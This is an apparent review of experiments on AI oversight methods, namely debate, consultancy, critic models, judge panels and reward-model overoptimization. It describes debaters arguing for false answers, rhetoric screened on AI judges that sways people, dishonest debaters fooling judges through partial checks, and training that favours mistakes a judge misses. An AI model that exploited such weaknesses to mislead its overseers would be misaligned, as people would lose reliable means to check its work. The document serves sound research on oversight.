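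Finding more flaws may not improve verdicts, because an evaluator who believes in an invented flaw will reject sound work. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) measured verdicts in *Confirmation bias*. They hired 106 freelancers to each answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, a constructed language. For every question, the freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of the freelancers also received six questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer.

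The suggested questions did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time, so a participant who accepted every one without doing research would have done as well. In the first wave, participants with suggestions did slightly worse than those without (72% against 74%). That gap disappeared in a smaller second wave, which paid a $15 bonus for each right answer.

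Poor advice from GPT-4 explains part of this. Experts looked at the 12 questions it had answered wrongly and judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes, was a second problem. After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong and even when they stood to earn the bonus. One explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". The research still helped somewhat, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

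Ten other people did the same task with web searches and no AI answer. They were right 73% of the time on average, and the best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers. With only ten people, this could be luck in recruiting, but it is still a reason to ask whether judges should see the model's answer before forming an opinion.

An earlier study in the same paper tested a setup closer to debate. Each of its 192 participants discussed four questions with the chatbot GPT-3.5, and half first read a model-written argument for each of the two answers. Across both groups, people were right 71% of the time after the conversation, worse than the 75% the model scored alone. People who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but the study found no reliable overall benefit from the arguments. The arguments did help on questions where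 the model's first answer was wrong, which are the cases oversight is meant to catch, though this result comes from an unplanned analysis.

The participants overcame a wrong first answer 72 times out of 192. In 20 of those cases, the chatbot had given the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. If a model's replies were more consistent, participants would have fewer clues to the right answer.

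**Deferring to the model.** Recchia and colleagues also reexamined the transcripts of the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On the MMLU exam questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, against 5.6), and accuracy was highest when they had not consulted it at all. This is consistent with participants answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model otherwise, a policy that helps only while people know things the model does not. Harder questions could also have led to longer conversations, so the pattern does not prove that participants followed this policy. The pattern did not appear on the story questions, whose answers nobody could have known beforehand.

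These results make open consultancy, in which the model defends the answer it believes, a hard baseline to beat. A judge who always defers to a good model's sincere answer matches the model's accuracy, compared with 50% for deferring to a consultant who is wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

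### Judges who already hold a view

Judges have no prior opinion about a hidden story, but they will have one on most questions that matter. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who accepted mainstream science on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges rated claims about the disease as true or false before and after hearing from GPT-4o, which argued from reference sources either as two opposed debaters or as a single consultant that was right half the time. The researchers ran 448 debate sessions and 448 consultant sessions.

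| Accuracy before → after (%) | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All judges | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges equally, by about seven points. The abstract reports that debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. The advantages differ because consultancy made the mainstream judges worse. For sceptics, the advantage could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

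In 140 sessions, the judge started out right and a lone consultant argued for the wrong verdict. About half of those judges changed their minds. Debate made such reversals rarer, with mainstream judges going from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Debate corrected 62% of judges who started out wrong with low confidence, but only 33% of those who started out wrong with high confidence.

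Rahman and colleagues repeated the exercise with GPT-4o as the judge. It was right 69.8% of the time after debates, about the same as people. When instructed to adopt the background and beliefs of a human participant, it was right 78.5% of the time if the debaters knew about this persona and 77.3% if they did not. However, these persona judges are poor substitutes for the people they imitate. They agreed with the human verdicts on 66% of debates, compared with the roughly 61% expected from two judges with the same accuracies and independent errors.

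Most people had heard the arguments about COVID-19 before the experiment. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules and controlled nuclear fusion. Each of the 507 participants first said which of two general statements was true, for example whether anybody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Next they chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States had constrained an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it had funded research and given up. They then either read a single debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned one copy acting as a consultant, and answered again.

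| Method | Sample | Before (%) | After (%) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3 | 48.8 | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 people | 41.3 | 57.6 | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 people | 50.6 | 58.4 | 1.0 |
| Debate, majority vote | 72 groups of three | 43.1 | 62.5 | 0.028 |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups of three | 45.8 | 65.3 | 0.028 |

The p-values are adjusted for the number of tests in the study, and the one for the related question comes from comparing final accuracy with guessing. Debate corrected 19 people and misled four, while consultancy corrected 16 and misled 18. Even so, consultancy raised average confidence more than debate did, from 57% to 73%.

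Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain than it appears in the table. The people who read debates started well below chance, so they had more errors to correct. After the sessions, the two groups were nine points apart, a gap that could easily arise by chance in samples of this size. When each group's change from before to after the sessions is compared instead, debate's advantage is about 19 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 36.

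The related question tested whether people had learned something about the topic or had only picked a winner. For instance, someone who had read the debate about American policy might be asked about a supersonic airliner's accident in 2000. Accuracy was 58.4%, almost the same as on the debated question but not significantly better than guessing. The interval for the difference between the two kinds of question runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better. Carro and colleagues read the similar accuracy as a sign that the benefit transfers, but the study leaves open whether it does.

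Weighted voting gave the highest accuracy. The researchers formed groups afterwards from people who had read the same debate but never met, and counted their votes either equally or in proportion to stated confidence. Weighting by confidence gave the right answer in 47 of the 72 groups, and equal votes in 45. Discussion did not significantly change accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% when participants discussed a debate with each other for a few minutes, and from 54.3% to 57.1% when they discussed it with two AI models.

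### AI judges of the same debates

Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to AI judges. When given no instructions about what to believe, most of these judges gained little from the debates, and some became less accurate.

| AI judge | Before debate (%) | After debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 |
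| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3 | 47.5 |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. The "weaker" models in the title are weaker than the debater, but most were far more accurate than the human judges both before and after the debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate could give such a judge little new information, and a skilled argument for the false statement could only make it less accurate. In the hidden-story experiments, the AI judges could not have had the answer beforehand, which may be why they gained so much more.

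The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold a true or a false belief about the general topic. The judges' accuracy then started near 50%, as it had for people. Debate raised it significantly for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 50% to 60%) and GPT-4o (from 54% to 61%), but not for the other three commercial models. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13% to 8% when it started with the false belief. The researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them good reason, so some of these results may measure how a model handles conflicting instructions.

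Panels of AI judges with assigned beliefs did not fix the problem. Voting among three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not significantly improve accuracy, and requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered it from 49% to 44%. When the copies discussed a debate without having to agree, a judge that disagreed with all the others switched 26% of the time when it was right and 18% of the time when it was wrong. In panels of different models with different personas, the lone dissenter was more likely to switch when it was wrong.

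### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

In all these experiments the debaters argued as best they could within the rules. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues gave one side a rhetorical advantage on purpose. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had AI models argue over two suspects in front of judges who had not read the story. Each story had one plain debate. In the other 64 debates, one side's speeches used one of four techniques:

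- anchoring, which gets judges to fix on what they heard first
- logical fallacies
- specialist jargon
- extra length

The technique helped the side accusing the real culprit in half of these debates and the side accusing an innocent suspect in the other half. Each of 369 participants judged one debate.

The techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). A side that would win half of the plain debates would win about 59% of the time when it used a technique and about 41% when its opponent did. Estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. Each estimate is based on only a fraction of the participants, so none was statistically significant alone, and the study does not show which technique works best.

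Six AI models first judged each debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and unscreened attempts might have less effect. A developer who selects outputs by an AI judge's verdict unintentionally applies the same kind of filter. In that sense, the study is a small demonstration that rhetoric selected using AI judges can also sway people. It does not show that models would find these techniques by themselves, since the researchers instructed the models to use them.

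Participants rarely noticed the manipulation. Only 30% could say afterwards which side had used a technique, and 11% could name it. Those who identified the side had voted for it less often than the others (48% versus 63%). Noticing manipulation may protect a judge, but participants were asked about it after they had given their verdict, and people may find it easier to see bias in a side they have just rejected.

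Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This 22-point gap is larger than the effect of the rhetoric, but speaking order may not have caused it. The order was fixed within each story, with the truthful side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the same gap would appear if the latter two were harder. Among the 242 people who explained their verdict, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time and the rest 46%. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether a checklist that directs judges to the evidence would help, as similar aids have helped judges in court.

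### How debate can help and still be open to manipulation

The benefit of debate over no debate is a separate measurement from a debater's ability to sway the verdict. Rahman and colleagues found that debate produced a gain of about seven points. This gain would disappear if the debater with the false answer could add 8.6 points through rhetoric and the debater with the true answer did not do the same. Under the same conditions, the 28-point gain in the hidden-story experiment would shrink to about 19. These calculations assume that an effect measured on detective stories carries over to other subjects, which nobody has tested.

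If both debaters use the same rhetoric, its effects should roughly cancel out, and average accuracy may hardly change. But a debater who stopped using it would lose votes whether defending the right or the wrong answer, so training on the verdicts rewards rhetoric as well as correct answers.

An average also combines judges and questions for which debate works well with others for which it works badly. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate more than doubled the accuracy of people who started with a false general belief, from 20% to 44%, but the false statement still won more than half of the debates in front of these judges. The debaters did not know what the judge believed. A system that had learned what most people wrongly believe, and could choose its claims, would mostly face judges of this kind.

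More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate in the hidden-story experiments, while rhetoric pulled judges towards either side in the detective experiments. These results seem to conflict, but a debater can become more persuasive either by finding better evidence or by presenting the same evidence more cleverly. In the hidden-story debates, a persuasive debater could find a better quotation, and the honest side had more good ones to find. In the detective experiments, Liu and colleagues kept the story evidence the same and mainly changed its presentation, which works as well for a false answer as for a true one. Whether debaters learn to find better evidence or to present it more cleverly will depend on what the judge can check. A tool that verifies quotations rewards debaters for finding good evidence, but many questions have no source text to quote from.

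## Experiments with weaker AI models as judges

People are slow and expensive judges, so researchers often let a weaker AI model judge a stronger one, which gives them thousands of verdicts instead of hundreds. It also lets them test debate on mathematics and code, where the judge can see everything the debaters see and lacks only the ability to work out the answer. In the experiments below, the researchers gave instructions to existing models, without training them to debate, and recorded the verdicts.

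### Debate compared with no help

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared the main methods on nine sets of two-choice questions, with 128 questions from each. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, as in the hidden-story experiments. In five, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The last set combined text with images. Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 made the arguments. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 itself and the weaker Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

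Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it did well against the harder baseline of a judge answering alone only where it supplied missing information. When an article was hidden from the judges, all except Gemma 7B gained from debate, though they all did better still when they read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden, debate made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate and made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1). It helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), but one such result among four judges is weak evidence of a benefit.

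Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had no capability gap with the debaters because it was judging copies of itself. Only the other two judges are then informative, and debate helped them slightly or not at all. If this reading is right, debate helps only judges that are weaker than the debaters but still able to follow their arguments.

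They also looked at debates in which one model defended the answer it believed. On the questions with nothing hidden, that answer was right 84% of the time. Without an opponent, the judge tended to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent, the judge caught many more of the wrong answers but rejected a few more of the right ones. Because 84% of the answers were right, each percentage point of accuracy lost on right answers cancels more than five gained on wrong ones. Overall accuracy can therefore stay level or fall even when the judge gets better at catching wrong answers, which matters most for training, and it fell for the weaker judges.

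Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference, and neither did choosing the most persuasive of four versions of each argument. Judges tended to do worse when they reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. More persuasive debaters made judges clearly more accurate when the article was hidden, as Khan and colleagues had found, but barely improved their accuracy when they could read it.

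### A critic that is free to agree

In these debates, one side always had to attack the answer, even when it was right. Elasky and colleagues dropped that requirement in a format they call proposer-critic debate:

1. The proposer solves a problem and submits its solution.
2. The critic, a second copy of the same model, says whether it thinks the solution is correct and why.
3. Both make further speeches.
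4. A weaker judge, who sees the problem and the whole exchange, decides whether the solution is correct.

The problems were 976 programming-contest tasks, where hidden tests determine whether a solution works, and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The baseline was open consultancy.

| Task | Proposer and critic (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, in points (95% interval) |
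|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (61%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (29%) | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped in three pairings and had no measurable effect in the other two, where a gain of up to three to five points could have gone unnoticed.

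Part of the first gain came from a weak consultancy baseline. The instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example itself. When Elasky and colleagues deleted these passages, the judge's macro-F1 after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.77, while its score after debate barely changed, so the gain shrank from 14.0 points to 7.3. They did not repeat this check on the puzzles, so the other two gains may also depend on the wording of the instructions.

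The extra compute a critic requires does not explain the gain on code. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two independent consultants instead of one, the larger Qwen judge did not clearly improve and the smaller one lost 5.6 points.

### What the critic and the judge must each do

The pairings that gained from debate differed from the two that did not in how well the critic could classify solutions compared with a judge that saw only the solution. The critic was slightly worse than the judge in the gpt-oss pairing and only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pairing. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them was not enough for debate to help, since this was true of all the debaters, including those in the two pairings that gained nothing.

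In the three pairings that gained, the judge's score after seeing the critic was within three points of the critic's own. This suggests that the critic's ability limits the judge's performance. Elasky and colleagues found further support for this when they replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the critic. Across both judges and both sets of instructions, scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 after consultancy but stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 after debate. The stronger judge gained less from the critic and did not reach a higher score with it. Under the simpler instructions, this judge scored 1.9 points higher after debate than after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

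The second part of the condition is that the judge checks the critic's claims, because a better critic doesn't help a judge who ignores its findings. In one programming task, the solver had to build a tree with a given number of nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. The proposer's program accepted totals that no tree can have. When the Qwen3.5-35B judge saw only the solution, it re-ran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out that the smallest possible total for n nodes is 2n − 1. The judge then worked through a three-node case, found that the program built a tree with a total of 5 when the input asked for less, and rejected the solution.

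In one task, the program gave the wrong output for an input of zero, and the critic named that input. The gpt-oss-20B judge wrote out a table of test cases, described a special rule for zero that the program did not contain, and accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

To see how common each behaviour was, the researchers had Claude Opus review transcripts in which the judge's verdict was right. In the three pairings that gained, the judge had done its own checking in 78–100% of these cases. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic but in only 16–31% with one. The smaller Qwen judge's rate fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. These two judges apparently treated the critic's opinion as a substitute for checking.

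Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings can suggest but not establish such a condition. Both parts of the condition failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether either part matters alone. The pairings that gained also used the most capable models, which may have differed in other ways. No person checked Claude's classification of the transcripts, although a drop from 82% to 16% is too large for small labelling errors to explain. The condition is still useful because a developer can easily test it before relying on debate, by comparing the critic with the judge on a small set of solutions whose correctness is known.

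### Rejecting wrong solutions

Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. The shares below are approximate and come from error counts that Elasky and colleagues published. The comparison with consultancy is inexact because the formats did not always cover the same solutions.

| Share of wrong solutions (%) | Judge accepts after consultancy | Critic endorses | Judge accepts after debate |
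|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by 35B | 61 | 27 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by 3 Flash | 49 | 22 | 22 |
| Opus 4.6, judged by 4.5 | 70 | 51 | 47 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by 20B | 42 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | 38 | 37 | 43 |

A one-sided explanation makes a judge more likely to accept both correct and incorrect solutions. On the puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash wrongly rejected correct solutions in 10.8% of all verdicts when it saw only the solution, and in 0.8% when it also saw the proposer's explanation, but its wrong acceptances rose from 13.3% to 18.3%. Adding the critic reduced wrong acceptances to 8.3% without bringing back the wrong rejections.

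Even so, the judge's false-positive rates after a successful debate were between 22% and 47%, which is high for a judge whose verdicts would serve as rewards. These rates were close to how often the critic itself missed errors. The Opus critic endorsed half of the wrong solutions it saw, and the judge accepted nearly as many.

Critics seldom invented problems in the puzzles, but they wrongly rejected correct code in 3–11% of all cases. A false account of what a program does can easily seem plausible to a judge who doesn't run it.

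A faulty answer key can also make a method look worse than it is. In earlier tests on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, debate appeared to raise the judge's false-positive rate to 90%, compared with 30% when the judge saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues traced this to faults in the tasks. An automated review flagged 57% of them for problems such as an ambiguous specification or a broken test. One task specified a series of dates that included both the first and last day, but its test required one day fewer. Both debaters solved the task as written and the judge agreed, but this verdict counted as an error under the answer key.

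### Why more rounds did not help

The gain remained when Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, leaving the judge only the solution and the critic's first assessment. In the three pairings that benefited, the judge reached the same verdict with and without the later speeches in 94–99% of cases. In the smaller Qwen pairing, rebuttals turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, with no improvement overall.

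After the critic names a possible flaw, the judge has to check it, and further argument seldom adds anything to check. Some rebuttals only repeated an error. For example, one critic misread a 6 as a 7 in a correct grid and called it an illegal colour. The proposer quoted the row again, and the critic repeated its objection. When the judge labelled solutions one at a time, a single round of criticism therefore did as well as a full debate and used less compute.

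In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a weaker judge is more accurate when debaters can change sides. They used expert-level questions on which two models had given different answers, one of them correct. When each model had to defend its original answer, the judge was right 49.2% of the time, about the same as random guessing. When the models could look for the exact point on which they disagreed and adopt each other's answer, the judge was right 62.1% of the time.

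This gain shifts much of the decision from the judge to the models. The method assumes that a judge will nearly always accept an answer that two models agree on, so the judge offers little protection if that answer is wrong. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are cooperative and acknowledge that a dishonest one would defeat both their method and debate.

### When a little checking made verdicts worse

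Checking claims helped the judges in the code and puzzle experiments, but a judge who can check only a few may draw the wrong conclusion from them. In a small experiment, a researcher used page-long descriptions of three invented continents and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B had the description and argued for opposite answers, three times per question. The judge did not have the description, but it could ask another copy of the 70B model whether the text supported a particular claim and get the reply "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

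| Questions the judge could ask | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonest debater wins, 70B judge (%) | 1.9 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Dishonest debater wins, 8B judge (%) | 18.6 | 21.4 | 26.1 | 23.0 | – |

The dishonest debater fooled the larger judge in about 6 of 318 debates with no questions and in about 30 with two questions. The smaller judge was also fooled more often with questions, although the first increase, from 18.6% to 21.4%, could be chance. The figure for 20 questions comes from only 39 debates, too few to show that enough questions would remove the problem.

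About 60% of the larger judge's new errors came from faulty replies to its questions about sound claims. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that an organisation had paid a penalty without dispute. The text recorded the payment and did not mention a dispute, so the reply should have been "not addressed". Instead it was "no", which made the honest debater look wrong. About 80% of the smaller judge's new errors occurred when it checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and then trusted that debater's conclusion.

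A better checker would remove many errors of the first kind, and more capable judges should make fewer of the second. The debates were also easy, since the larger judge was right 98% of the time with no checks. The result is still a reason for caution about partial verification. With the quotation tool used by Khan and colleagues, judges didn't have to choose what to check. When judges can check only a few statements, they can choose the wrong ones, and a debater could fill its speeches with true statements that prove nothing.

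### Panels of judges that share their mistakes

Another way to strengthen a weak judge is to add more judges. *SLMJury*, a June 2026 study, compared 16 models with at most 14 billion parameters as judges of solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems. Each model gave 64,824 verdicts per setting. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, while the ten possible three-model panels of the five best judges scored between 88.82% and 89.61%. The best panel therefore beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points, half the standard error of about 0.12 points at this level of accuracy.

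Discussion made the judges less accurate. The best mixed group scored 3.29 points below its strongest member, and a group of Qwen3-4B copies scored 0.77 points below a single copy. The researchers suggest that a verdict of only "correct" or "incorrect" gives judges little to discuss, so a confident judge that is wrong can persuade one that was right. But these judges had an easier task than a real overseer would, because they could compare each solution with a reference answer.

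Shared errors explain why these panels gained so little. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* expresses their effect as the number of independent judges that a panel is worth, where K is the size of the panel and ρ the average correlation between its members' errors:

K ÷ (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Nine leading models from seven model families judged how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from the other or contradicts it. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The test treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer,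 so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

The pattern also appears where answers are less open to interpretation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that on multiple-choice questions, models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

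**Why models rate similar models highly**

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures how much models' mistakes overlap. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. The measure therefore counts only agreement beyond chance. It treats two wrong answers as agreement only if they are the same.

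They then had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. A judge that shares a model's misconception doesn't recognize the error. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

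Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. In one pair, a model from Google and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. If the trend continues, individual AI judges will improve, but agreement between them will become weaker evidence that an answer is right.

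**Choosing judges from different families.** The obvious remedy is a judge from another developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much this can achieve. If two models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims they see, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

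Suppose two judge models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of them. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%. Cutting each model's error rate to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it more, to 6.8%.

Using simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in mixed pairs. With a second type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs. Model family is therefore a poor guide to choosing a second judge, and error rate is a better one.

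Shared errors limit debate in a similar way. Elasky and colleagues tested only critics that were copies of the proposer. In 85–100% of cases where a critic they reviewed endorsed a wrong solution, it had accepted the proposer's approach instead of testing it. A critic from another model family might miss fewer of these errors, but the study did not include one.

### Debaters that nobody trained to win

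In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, wrong solutions were ordinary mistakes by a model trying to solve the problem, and were not optimized to get past that particular critic and judge. Debaters that deliberately defended false answers were following instructions. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that earlier honesty training may have handicapped such debaters, as it may have in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. The high accuracy of judges in such tests may therefore be partly due to the models' lack of skill at deception.

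The tests may also underrate debate. Its theoretical guarantees apply to debaters who have learned the best strategy from the judge's verdicts, but these models had no such training. The judges were also unprepared, since developers mostly train and test models on answering questions directly. Kenton and colleagues suspect that some training in judging debates would improve their performance.

Results from untrained debaters can therefore mislead in either direction, and they seem to have done so for rebuttals. Rebuttals added nothing in the 2024 and 2026 tests with untrained models. But when Kenton and colleagues trained models through debate in 2026, a rebuttal from the solver helped when the judge was weak, making the solver nearly as accurate as one trained with a stronger judge and no rebuttal.

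## Training a model against a fixed judge

When a developer trains a model using a fixed judge's verdicts as rewards, every error the judge makes in the model's favour reinforces the behaviour that led to it.

In a hypothetical example, a solver works on problems that are too hard for it, so all its solutions are wrong. In 95% of them the mistake is easy to see, and the judge accepts 10% of these. In the other 5% the mistake is deep in a calculation, and the judge accepts 70% of these. The developer trains the solver only on accepted solutions, so each round weights each kind's share by its acceptance rate.

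| Training rounds | Solutions with a hidden mistake (%) | Wrong solutions the judge accepts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 13 |
| 1 | 27 | 26 |
| 2 | 72 | 53 |
| 3 | 95 | 67 |

The judge's ability to spot each kind of mistake does not change during training. The solver can learn to make mistakes the judge misses without knowing anything about the judge or intending to deceive it, because training reinforces whatever the judge accepts. On easier problems, where the solver sometimes finds the right answer and the judge accepts it more often than any wrong one, the same process reinforces correct answers. Training on imperfect verdicts can therefore make the solver more accurate at first and less accurate later.

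### Reward that rises and then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this rise and fall. Developers usually train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, then optimize a language model to score well on it. Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true score. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a smaller reward model and tracked the gold model's score for its answers.

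They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the distribution of outputs has moved from that of the starting model. If d is the square root of this divergence, then under best-of-N selection

true reward = d(α − βd)

Here α is how fast the true reward rises at first, and β is how strongly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). It falls back to zero at twice that distance.

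For best-of-N selection the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which grows slowly. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the curve looks like this:

| Versions per answer (N) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Eight versions give 80% of the best possible gain. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data with N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning they found a different curve, d(α − β log d), which also rises to a peak and then falls. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point for a similar change in reward, so the same divergence does not mean the same amount of optimization under the two methods.

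Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. The size of the language model made little difference, though the experiments compared only two sizes, which is too few to establish a trend. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

Gao and colleagues think the true reward falls mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores long after extra length has stopped being useful. Random noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, some answers would be selected for lucky scores, but the true reward would keep rising. Gao and colleagues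 did not consider their models capable of manipulating the reward model on purpose, and they warn that the curves may not hold for models that are.

They also calculated the possible gain from replacing the judge during training. Splitting the reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a reward model trained on fresh labels, would add βd log k to the true reward. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which they did not test.

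The problem persists without a separate reward model. Some methods train a language model directly on preference comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's comparisons in place of the true reward and found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods.

**How much data supports how much optimization.** The 2022 formula does not say how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain from M comparisons and a divergence of at most K. Apart from constants, the gain cannot grow faster than

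√(the smaller of log M and K)

The formula fitted the experiments closely (R² of 97–99%). A gold model with 70 billion parameters supplied up to 300,000 comparisons to reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The practical advice is to increase K in step with log M. Less optimization wastes some of the data, and with more, the model starts to exploit the reward model's errors.

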